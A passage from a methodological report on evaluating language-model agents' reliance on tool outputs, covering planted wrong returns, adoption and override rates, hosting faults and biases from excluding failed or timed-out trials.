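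Imitation services need testing too. *ClawsBench* (2026) built copies of Gmail, Slack and three other applications, and found 11 recurring types of bug in them by comparing their responses with recordings from real accounts. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to generate the results of 281 customer-service tools, since live tools would impose rate limits and might alter real customer data. The evaluator can't tell whether a generated result is wrong without a separate record of the correct value.

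Replayed responses or a tested copy are usually better than live services for measuring tool-following, because the evaluator can establish the correct value in advance. Live services are necessary to measure how often the tool fails in actual use.

### Running the tools without the model

Evaluators should test any tool before the model uses it. The first step is to fix and record the versions of the tools and the harness. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) warns that automatic updates can shift scores from one day to the next, and recommends recording the operating system and the tool, model and harness versions with every result. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that evaluators should detect API interruptions and stop the evaluation when one occurs.

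Next, the evaluator collects requests whose correct answers are known from a source other than the tool. These requests should resemble what the model will send, including its likely mistakes. For a database, those mistakes include misnamed filters, mistyped dates and requests for more records than the service allows. A few trial runs with the model can supply examples.

A script then sends the requests in place of the model, using the same harness, resource limits and number of simultaneous requests as the real test. It should run at several times of day, since Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that scores varied with the hour. Testing the tool by hand isn't enough, as Le and colleagues' commands showed. If the agent software can't accept scripted calls, a short pilot with the model can at least reveal unexplained delays.

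Each return is either correct, a loud error or a silent error, which gives two rates:

loud error rate = returns with a visible failure ÷ all requests

silent error rate = normal-looking wrong returns ÷ all requests

A request that returns nothing is a loud error if the harness reports the failure, and a silent error if the model receives an ordinary-looking empty result that should have had content. If 400 requests produce 20 loud errors and 8 silent ones, the loud error rate is 5% and the silent error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4% for the silent rate.

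For requests without a known answer, the evaluator can check whether the tool's responses are consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues check that the number of records meeting a condition and the number not meeting it add up to the total. If a catalogue has 200 tumour samples and 120 of them passed a quality check, a request for those that didn't should return 80. A service that ignores the quality filter returns 200 for both requests, which add up to 400 instead of 200. A simpler check is to change the filter's value and see whether the count changes. This caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that the APIs had ignored. Neither check can detect a fault that affects every response consistently, such as an outdated database.

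Finding no errors is reassuring only if the test was large enough. If a tool fails on a share *r* of requests and the checks catch a share *s* of the failures, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent requests is

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ

To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the probability of finding no errors has to be below 0.05 when *r* = 0.05. With perfect checks, that takes 59 requests. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) face the same problem when searching records of test runs for broken tools and other flaws. They calculate that they need about 75 records if human reviewers catch 80% of the flaws, and about 120 if an automated scanner catches half, which agrees with the formula. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 requests even with perfect checks.

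The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an outage can affect many requests in a row. Spreading the requests over several days gives a better estimate than sending them all in one hour. If the tool is a language model, the evaluator should also repeat each request, because the tool may return a correct result once and a wrong one the next time.

The evaluator records both rates for each tool and type of request before the model's first trial, then runs the same requests again after the last trial. If the silent error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the tool probably changed during the test, and the evaluator has to find out when it changed before pooling the trials.

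## Testing models with deliberately wrong tool returns

Accidental tool errors are hard to learn from because they may be rare, they tend to occur on harder tasks, and the evaluator may not know the correct value. An experimenter who plants the errors chooses which items receive them and knows both the correct and the false values.

### How to plant an error

With the calculator as an example, the procedure has six steps:

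1. Run the tool on the item and keep the real return, such as "17 × 24 = 408".
2. Choose the false value, say 418, before testing any model, and use it for every model and every repetition.
3. Change only the part of the return that bears on the answer, so that the model receives "17 × 24 = 418" in the usual format.
4. Check that the false value is wrong, that it appears in the edited return, and that the correct value has gone.
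5. Deliver the edited return in place of the real one, and confirm in the log that it reached the model's context.
6. Run the same items with the unaltered return, and again without the tool.

The checks in step 4 take more work when the return is text. A search result about Germany's chancellor might name the wrong person in its text but still have the right name in its web address, so the model gets both answers. The false value may also be defensible. For example, a "wrong" release date for a film may be the right date in another country.

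The runs with unaltered returns show whether the model can use the tool at all. If the model seldom reports correct returns, a low rate of adopting wrong ones is not evidence of caution.

### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five models each equation with a calculator's output. If the correct answer was 25, a false output might be 21 (a wrong digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (the wrong sign).

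When the calculator returned false outputs, accuracy fell as much as 47% below the models' best results without a calculator. Accuracy dropped sharply in every case except when GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 received answers with the wrong sign.

When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to check its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with false outputs from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 was already at 86% and gained 3 points. Sun and colleagues also tried giving the models a confidence score for the calculator, but they computed it from the distance between the false output and the correct answer, which is information a real calculator doesn't have.

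In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject an output, and half of the outputs were correct. Without any warning or reasoning steps, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time and Command-R 62%. When warned, the smaller models rejected more outputs, including many correct ones. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. For example, changing 123 to 119 alters two digits but shifts the value by only 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and shifts the value by 246.

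The study has two limits as a test of tool-following. The researchers pasted the calculator's output into the prompt, so the models never made a tool call. They also measured accuracy, which falls both when a model copies a false output and when it makes its own mistake.

### Altering the returns of three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models that made their own tool calls, and counted how often the planted value itself appeared in the final answer.

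For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and let the models write their own queries. Each search returned up to five results. Another language model rewrote the relevant titles and passages to support a false answer. If no result addressed the question, it added the false answer to the most relevant one. It also removed the correct answer from web addresses but kept the domains. The researchers excluded any result in which they still detected a known form of the correct answer.

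Each question had three false answers. The first was a plausible answer, such as a former chancellor's name. The second was the correct answer to an unrelated question, and the third was an invented name or an absurd number, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971.

The sub-agent task covered 45 documents: older papers, papers too recent for the models to know, and nineteenth-century novels. Models had to summarise three documents per request and could ask a sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each. One altered version of the summary replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, said that the design relied on convolution instead of attention. The other version kept every true claim and added a false one. The researchers read every altered summary.

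For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems and rescaled every number that the model's code printed. If *o* is the real output, the false output is

*s* × *o* × *r* or *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

The value of *p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is either +1 or −1. In the plausible condition, *p* lies between 1 and 100, and half of the draws are below about 10. If the real output is 408 and *p* is 25, the model receives 510, 326.4, −510 or −326.4. These four outputs are equally common, so half of the false outputs have the wrong sign even in the plausible condition.

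### Adoption of plausible and implausible errors

The table shows the mean rates across the 14 models.

| Tool and type of error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
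| Code executor: scaled by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor: scaled by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Models adopted implausible search answers much less often than plausible ones, but they still adopted answers to unrelated questions in about one in eight trials. In the code task, larger errors reduced adoption by only 11 percentage points.

The averages hide large differences between models. With plausible errors, adoption in the search task ranged from 41.1% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the false outputs in the code task but 67.7% of the false search answers, so a model's result with one tool does not reliably predict its behaviour with another.

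The smaller search test, with 90 questions, covered four more capable models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0% when a question counted as known after one correct answer.

Models adopted 35.5% of the code executor's false outputs on average, but the rate was 56.3% when the output had the right sign and 14.7% when it had the wrong sign. An experimenter who kept every sign intact would have reported a rate of about 56% from the same problems and models. When the sign was right, models adopted 20.5% of false sums, compared with 64.4% of false products.

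The sub-agent's rates have a different complication, because a short summary can leave a claim out. When the sub-agent's reports were correct, six of the models conveyed the main claim in an average of 68.1% of their final summaries. When a false claim replaced it, the same models adopted the false claim in 39.0%. If a false claim is as likely to make it into a summary as a true one, the models adopted it in about 39.0 ÷ 68.1 = 57% of the cases where they would have reported the claim. The override rate for this tool is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 14.9% to 40.7%), partly because there were only 45 documents.

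Errors also spread through longer tasks. In one extension, models had to look up a fact, convert it to a number using a table, and use that number in a calculation. Accuracy was over 98% when both tools worked, and between 20% and 26% when both returned plausible errors.

### The same output from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models altered content without a tool call, presenting it either as something the user had supplied or under a "Context" heading. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors in each case.

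| Task | Tool call | From the user | Under a "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

In the search and sub-agent tasks, the source made little difference to adoption, apart from a rise under the "Context" heading in search. In the code task, adoption almost disappeared when the number came from the user. For example, GPT-5.4-nano's rate fell from 60.4% to 1.0%.

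When the user supplied a correct number, the models' accuracy was about 97%, compared with an average of 86% when they worked alone, so they weren't simply ignoring the user. They apparently benefited from correct numbers while rejecting nearly all of the false ones. Having a number to compare with may have prompted them to check their own working.

The conditions differed in more than whether the number came from a tool or a person, so the result doesn't establish that models trust tools more than people. With the executor, the prompt told the model to use the tool, and the model wrote the code that produced the number. When the user supplied the number, the model had no tool to call. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tool access and the structure of the interaction varied along with how the number was presented.

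An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. One version of the experiment would keep the tool but drop the instruction to use it. In another, the user would supply the same program and its output, to test whether the code makes the number more convincing.

Until someone does this, results from pasted outputs shouldn't be used in place of results from tool calls, at least for arithmetic. The broken-calculator study also pasted its outputs into the prompt, yet its models often copied them. The prompt's instruction to refer to the tool's output may have contributed, but the models were also much older.

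### When following a wrong return is reasonable

The search experiment gave models little reason to doubt the false answer. Every result that addressed the question supported it, the results appeared to come from several websites, and the correct answer no longer appeared. A person in the same position might well believe the results.

The override rate partly addresses this objection, since it counts only questions that the model can answer without the tool. But the evaluator identifies those questions with an answer key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't tell whether a given question is one it gets right.

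Suppose that a tool is right with probability *a*, the model alone is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the tool is the right one with probability

*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

If a code executor is right 99.9% of the time and the model 90% of the time, the executor is right in about 99% of the cases where they disagree. Always siding with the executor is then a good policy, but a model that did so would have an override rate of 100% in a test with planted errors. If the model were right 99.9% of the time and the tool 99%, the tool would be right in only 9% of disagreements, and always siding with it would be a mistake.

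Outdated knowledge is another good reason to defer to the search results. The search prompt gave the date as 21 April 2026, so a model could reasonably treat some of what it had learned as out of date. This reason can't explain most of the overrides, though, because they were almost as common for facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" when given the altered results.

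Overtrust is easiest to establish when the return is obviously wrong. For example, 17 × 24 can't be negative, whatever its exact value, and "11" can't be the name of Germany's chancellor. On known items, models adopted 15.5% of the code outputs that had a plausible size but the wrong sign, and 6.6% of the search answers taken from unrelated questions. These rates are far below the headline figures, but adopting such returns is much harder to justify.

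Models can also lose accuracy by departing from a tool, even one that makes errors. In the experiment by Wang and Vemuri, the tool was a graph neural network that classified papers, and its errors were natural, not planted. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network almost every time, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with it in only 53% and 60% of cases. Those two models reached 32% and 36% accuracy, compared with 49% for the network alone, so they would have done better by copying it. In a test with only planted errors, the same tendency to depart from the tool would have lowered their adoption rates and made them look more discerning.

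This may also explain why findings on model size seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted planted errors less often, with exceptions for some tools. Wang and Vemuri found that agreement with the network rose from 60% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97–98% for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion. The smallest model often disagreed with the network and lost accuracy as a result, so its lower agreement probably reflects weaker ability rather than better judgment.

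### Wrong returns compared with no returns

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a wrong return does more harm than a tool that returns nothing, by adding a condition in which the model could still call its tool but received no evidence. The prompt, available actions and step limit stayed the same, and only the content of the returns changed. This avoids a weakness of baselines with no tool at all, which usually need a different prompt.

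The table shows scores out of 100. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. In FEVER, models verify claims, and in GSM8K, they solve math word problems. Both scores measure accuracy.

| Task and model | Correct returns | No evidence | Wrong returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
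| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, models scored lower with wrong returns than with none, but they didn't necessarily adopt false answers at the corresponding rate. In the first three rows, the wrong returns were paragraphs from pages other than the one requested, which didn't support any particular false answer. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average, which suggests that it kept searching until it had almost run out of steps. The FEVER score is lower than random guessing among a few labels would give, so many trials probably ended without a usable verdict or with a verdict that the evidence was insufficient.

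Search results that looked more relevant lowered scores slightly less. When Qwen2.5-7B received pages on related topics that lacked the necessary facts, it scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, less than half what it scored with no evidence.

The calculator test is closer to the code-executor experiment. Zhang and colleagues shifted the calculator's whole-number results by about 10%. The model's accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful. The pilot used 100 problems and one model.

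In the no-evidence condition, a model may waste steps on a tool that returns nothing, so its score can slightly understate what it knows. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 of the 300 HotpotQA questions correctly in this condition and 73 when asked directly, without the tool loop.

### Whether another call could expose the error

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model that checked its answer by repeating a tool call would have got a result that seemed to confirm it. The same search query returned the same altered results, and a different query returned new results, which the editor altered to support the same false answer. The sub-agent returned the same summary every time, and the code executor used the same scaling factor throughout a problem.

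The code executor's fault was the easiest of the three to detect, because the executor rescaled every number it printed. If the factor is 1.25, a program that prints 1 returns 1.25, which reveals the fault. A program that prints whether 17 × 24 equals 408 still correctly returns "True", because the output contains no number to rescale. Nearly every model made more calls in the code task when the outputs were false. Extra calls help only if they test the executor in a different way, since rerunning the multiplication would return the same false product.

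To test what happens when later calls can expose the error, Zhang and colleagues altered only the first search on each HotpotQA question and left the rest working normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it scored when all returns were correct. GPT-4o was also much more robust to a single wrong result at the start than to wrong results throughout.

Persistent errors therefore test something different from temporary ones. A planted error that appears in every further call resembles an outdated database, while one that disappears resembles a single bad web page. Researchers who publish an adoption rate should state which kind they planted. For search, a useful intermediate test would alter some results and leave the correct answer in others, so the model could notice the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used such mixtures, with one false result among five, to train models to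 resist errors, but not in their main test.

A model might not make another tool call even when one could help. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, the network tool had a separate function that returned a warning score. The tool's description said this score would be higher when the prediction was more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B could make up to six calls, but it made only one in 83% of queries and rarely checked the score. The experiment doesn't establish that checking it would have improved the model's answers.

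### Prompts that ask models to check

Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six models. One was to compare a return with the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task, another was to investigate conflicts by making further tool calls, and the third was to report conflicts to the user. For each instruction, the table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors and how accurate they were when the returns were correct.

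| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

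The verify instruction reduced adoption with all three tools without meaningfully lowering average accuracy. The compare instruction worked better for search and the sub-agent, but it lowered accuracy when returns were correct. In search, nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a percentage point.

The effect of the instruction to verify on adoption also varied by model. In the code task, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma-4-31B's practically unchanged.

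Some apparent gains came from changes in the sample. With the instruction to compare, GPT-5.4-mini's adoption of false search answers fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. But the instruction also changed which questions returned the false answer to the model. On the 316 questions where the model received that answer both with and without the instruction, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. On another 85 questions, the model received the false answer only with the instruction, and it adopted the answer on 13 of them. So most of the 16-point drop came from adding easier questions.

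The search test also limited how much the instruction to verify could help. Models were told to look for independent evidence, but the editor altered the results of every new search to support the same false answer. The 5-point reduction may underestimate the instruction's effect with a tool that makes only isolated errors.

Other measures had modest effects. When Yang and colleagues labeled the search results "low reliability" and told models to consider the label, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high reliability" label, it was 74.9%. Training had less consistent effects. For Qwen3-30B, the best result came from training it to prefer answers that did not adopt a false return. This cut adoption from 83.1% to 78.4% but also lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 91.1% when the returns were correct.

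A warning in the prompt also had a limited effect in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points when 30%, 50% or 70% of search results were wrong.

In a further experiment, the harness did the checking instead of the model. For each query, it drew two results and withheld them if they differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, this blocked every wrong result, but the model's score rose by at most 5.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

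When the check filters out a wrong result, the model has to answer without it. With 70% of results wrong, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions Qwen could answer without evidence. On the other 240, success fell by 5.4 points, though that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). The check also depends on the two results being drawn independently. If the error were persistent, like the sub-agent's stored summary, both results would agree and the harness would accept them.

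## Controlling which responses and trials enter the sample

An experiment with correctly planted errors can still give the wrong rate if responses or trials go missing, or if the evaluator counts the wrong ones. These problems can arise in two kinds of sampling. A language model samples its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and a fault here can cut a response short or corrupt it. Evaluators sample in the statistical sense when they choose which trials to run and which to count.

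### Responses that stop early

Evaluators normally limit the number of tokens in a response. Suppose a working calculator returns 408 for 17 × 24, and the model writes "The calculator gives 408. To check, 17 × 20 = 340" and then hits the limit. A grader that takes the last number in the text records 340, and one that requires a marked final answer records no answer. Both count the response as ignoring the tool, although the model was still checking the tool's result.

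Suppose the model gives the tool's answer, 408, in 80 of 100 trials, gives another number in 10, and runs out of tokens in the other 10. Counting the unfinished responses as not following the tool gives a tool-following rate of 80%. Leaving them out raises the rate to 89%, but this also biases the rate, because the token limit tends to remove responses in which the model checks the tool. Rerunning each unfinished trial until a response finishes introduces the same bias.

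The provider hosting a model may also apply a lower limit than the one the evaluator set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, tested several open models on the same 198 multiple-choice questions through different providers. Some providers cut responses off below their advertised limits. Others returned empty or partial responses before reaching any limit, or refused requests because of rate limits. One provider never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

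The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the providers Together and Fireworks, but below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud. The latter two were among the providers that returned empty or cut-off responses. Losing half of the responses would lower a score from 80% to 40% without any change in the model. By comparison, when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for another model, the average score stayed between 74% and 80%.

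In this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong answers. On its own benchmark site, it almost always clears such errors before publishing a score. Counting failures as wrong answers is useful to someone choosing a provider, who needs to know how often requests fail, but measuring a model's behaviour requires the answers the model would have given.

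### Tool calls that never reach the tool

A hosting fault can also lose the tool call itself. Kimi K2 is an open model from Moonshot AI, and other companies can host it. Moonshot publishes a set of requests to check whether a host's tool calls match those of Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran about 4,000 of these requests on vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

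| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The engineer found three causes. First, vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. Second, when an earlier message was empty, vLLM inserted a stray fragment of code into the prompt. Third, the part of vLLM that reads tool calls discarded some usable calls because their identifiers lacked an expected prefix.

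An evaluator who saw only the first attempt might conclude that Kimi K2 tends to answer from memory. The repaired version made 1,325 calls, close to the official figure, but about a quarter were invalid, including some for tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service restricts the model to the offered tools, so an evaluator who uses it is measuring the model together with this safeguard.

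Moonshot AI has since extended its checks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Temperature, for example, sets how often the model picks less probable tokens. Moonshot now enforces its recommended settings on its own service. Its test for other hosts first checks that they enforce these settings too, then covers tasks such as long mathematical answers and tool calls.

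The version of the tool-call test documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays Moonshot's requests and compares the host's calls with a stored record from Moonshot's service. Passing shows that a host behaves like Moonshot's service, but the host's calls could still be wrong. The record is also an inexact standard, since two versions of Moonshot's own service made 1,286 and 1,301 calls on the same requests.

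Sometimes the model itself produces a call that the harness can't run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls into its message text instead of sending them as structured requests, in an average of 1.8 turns per trial. Those calls never ran and the log contains no tool event for them, but someone reading the transcript may believe the model consulted the tool.

### Faults on the provider's servers

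A provider can also return complete, normal-looking responses that are worse than the model usually gives. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The second fault occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, which produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

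The third fault, in which the server drops the most likely token, could directly affect tool-following. If a calculator has returned 418 and the model is about to copy it, the digits of 418 are probably the most likely next tokens. Dropping them makes the model write something else, and the grader records that the model departed from the tool's output.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. With the third fault, the same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. An outside evaluator is even less likely to notice such faults, but can limit their effect by alternating runs with and without the tool, which spreads a fault over both conditions. If all the runs without a tool take place on 24 August and all the runs with one on 31 August, the difference between them includes the effect of any fault that began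 in between. The evaluator should also log the time of each request, to be able to find the affected trials if the provider later announces a fault.

### Trials in which the fault never occurred

Even if every response is complete, some trials may not test what the evaluator planned. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* shows how many trials this can affect. It used 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in which a simulated user makes several requests in turn. The researcher drew the tasks at random from 312 that met fixed criteria and froze the list before running any trials. Six models attempted each task with no fault and with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silent wrong value. With repeats and an extra prompt condition, this came to 1,920 trials.

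Each fault was planned to occur once, around the middle of the task. Timeouts and wrong values could affect almost any call, so they occurred in 99% and 97% of their trials. The other two faults could occur only when the model called one particular tool, so the missing-tool fault occurred in 273 of its 384 trials (71%). The analysis excluded trials in which the planned fault never occurred.

In the table, a model "reacted" if it treated the result as a problem, and "recovered" if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Both percentages are out of the trials in which the fault occurred.

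| Condition | Trials with the fault | Reacted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | (none) | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 of 384 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 of 384 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 of 384 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 374 of 384 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The fault never occurred in 111 of the 384 missing-tool trials, so the models had nothing to react to in those trials. Counting all 384 would lower the reaction rate from 91.2% to 65%, and a rate of 40% among the other 273 would fall to 28%. The recovery rate would rise from 39.9% to about 47% if the 111 trials matched a fault-free run as often as fault-free runs match each other. The models would then seem to react to the missing tool less often, and recover from it more often, than they did.

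Leaving out the 111 trials is therefore right, but because the fault's occurrence depends on the model's own choices, the 273 trials over-represent tasks on which the models used the expected tool. If one model encounters the fault mostly on easy tasks and another mostly on hard ones, their reaction rates aren't comparable. The evaluator should report how often each model encountered the fault, and compare models on the tasks where both did. Yang and colleagues followed the same principle in their comparison on 316 shared questions.

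The fault-free trials also had to be filtered, because the simulated systems produce genuine errors, such as a failed login, and models acknowledged these 90% of the time. The 26.8% baseline therefore covers only the 306 fault-free trials in which the call being judged succeeded. If the other 78 all contained genuine errors, including them would have raised the baseline to about 40% and made the models look more prone to false alarms.

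### What detection and recovery measure

The recovery figures need their own baseline because the models' behavior varies between runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Without the baseline, a reader would think timeouts had prevented recovery in 40% of the trials.

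Silent wrong values barely changed the recovery rate, although the models failed to react in 41% of the trials that contained them. Recovery here depends on the state of the simulated system, and a model can adopt an error without changing that state, for example by reading a wrong account balance and repeating it to the user. The recovery rate therefore doesn't measure how often models adopt errors.

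Models recovered in almost the same share of trials whether they reacted to the fault (55.6%) or not (55.7%). But this comparison combines different types of fault, and wrong values were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from. With the type of fault held constant, models that reacted had higher odds of recovery (odds ratio 1.51). With the model also held constant, the ratio fell to 1.29, and the remaining association could be due to chance (*p* = 0.098).

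The six models formed three pairs, each with a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions reacted less often, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two versions. Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen pair, and DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write calls as text complicates the comparison in another pair, so the result may not hold for reasoning models in general.

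In the extra condition, one pair of models were told to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected. Their reaction rate for silent wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A similar warning had helped in Sun and colleagues' calculator experiment, but the models in that experiment judged a single output and didn't have to spot the problem in the middle of a longer task.

### When to exclude failed trials

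A trial may also end without a usable result. To break down how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, kept only trials that ended in a pass, a completed wrong answer or an agent timeout. They removed the rest, about 27% of all trials, as infrastructure failures such as sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions by the provider.

They kept trials that timed out and graded whatever state the agent had left behind. Of these trials, 11.8% passed. An agent can complete the work and still be running when time expires, for example because it is checking its solution. Counting every timeout as a failure would misgrade such trials.

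Excluding timeouts would also have favoured slow agents. In this invented example, each agent makes 100 attempts:

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, correct | 40 | 60 |
| Finished, wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Timed out, work passes | 6 | 1 |
| Timed out, work fails | 44 | 9 |
| Score with timeouts graded | 46% | 61% |
| Score with timeouts excluded | 80% | 67% |

The slow agent's 80% covers only the half of the attempts it could finish, which are probably the easy ones.

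Timeouts account for over half of the failed trials in the study, ranging from 18% in one harness to 68% in another. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. When Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, so speed accounted for much of it. A report that includes timed-out trials should therefore state the time limit.

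Whether to exclude a trial depends on whether the model's behaviour could have caused the failure. An expired password or a sandbox that never starts would have stopped any model, so excluding or repeating the trial gives no model an advantage. But whether a trial times out or reaches a token limit depends on how long the model worked or how much it wrote, so excluding those trials removes long or wordy attempts from the sample.

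Many failures fall between these cases. The provider sets the rate limit, but a model that makes 20 calls is more likely to hit it than one that makes 2. A sandbox crash may be random or may result from the model's approach, as with the containers that ran out of memory. Evaluators can look for failures that depend on the model's behavior by comparing the share of excluded trials across models, tasks and conditions.

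Losing 27% of trials can distort a score substantially if the losses are uneven across tasks. An agent that succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, with 50 trials of each, would have a true score of 50%. If infrastructure failures remove 27 trials at random, the expected score stays at 50%, but if all 27 come from the hard tasks, it rises to about 61%.

Evaluators sometimes exclude whole tasks or models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported results for two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* dropped two models because repeated rate limits had kept them from completing any trials. Dropping a model that produced nothing doesn't distort the other models' rates, but dropping tasks is harmless only if the missing tasks resemble the rest.

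### The danger of looking only at wrong answers

Evaluators often read the transcripts of failed trials, which is a good way to find faults but gives a poor estimate of how often a model follows its tools.

In this example, a calculator is right 90% of the time, a model on its own is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the model wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of trials, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The example leaves out the remaining trials, in which both are right or both are wrong. When the two disagree, the model follows the tool 80% of the time, whichever is right.

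| Conflict | Share of trials | Model follows the tool | Model trusts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right, model wrong | 27% | 21.6% (right answer) | 5.4% (wrong answer) |
| Tool wrong, model right | 7% | 5.6% (wrong answer) | 1.4% (right answer) |

The wrong answers make up 5.4% + 5.6% = 11.0% of trials. The model trusted itself in 5.4 ÷ 11.0 = 49% of the wrong answers, but in only 1.4 ÷ 23.0 = 6% of the right ones. An evaluator who reads only the wrong answers will conclude that the model trusts itself about half the time, when the rate across right and wrong answers together is 20%.

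If *x* is the share of trials in which only the tool is right, *y* the share in which only the model is right, and *f* the probability of following the tool in a conflict, then

share of wrong answers in which the model trusted itself = *x*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*x*(1 − *f*) + *yf*]

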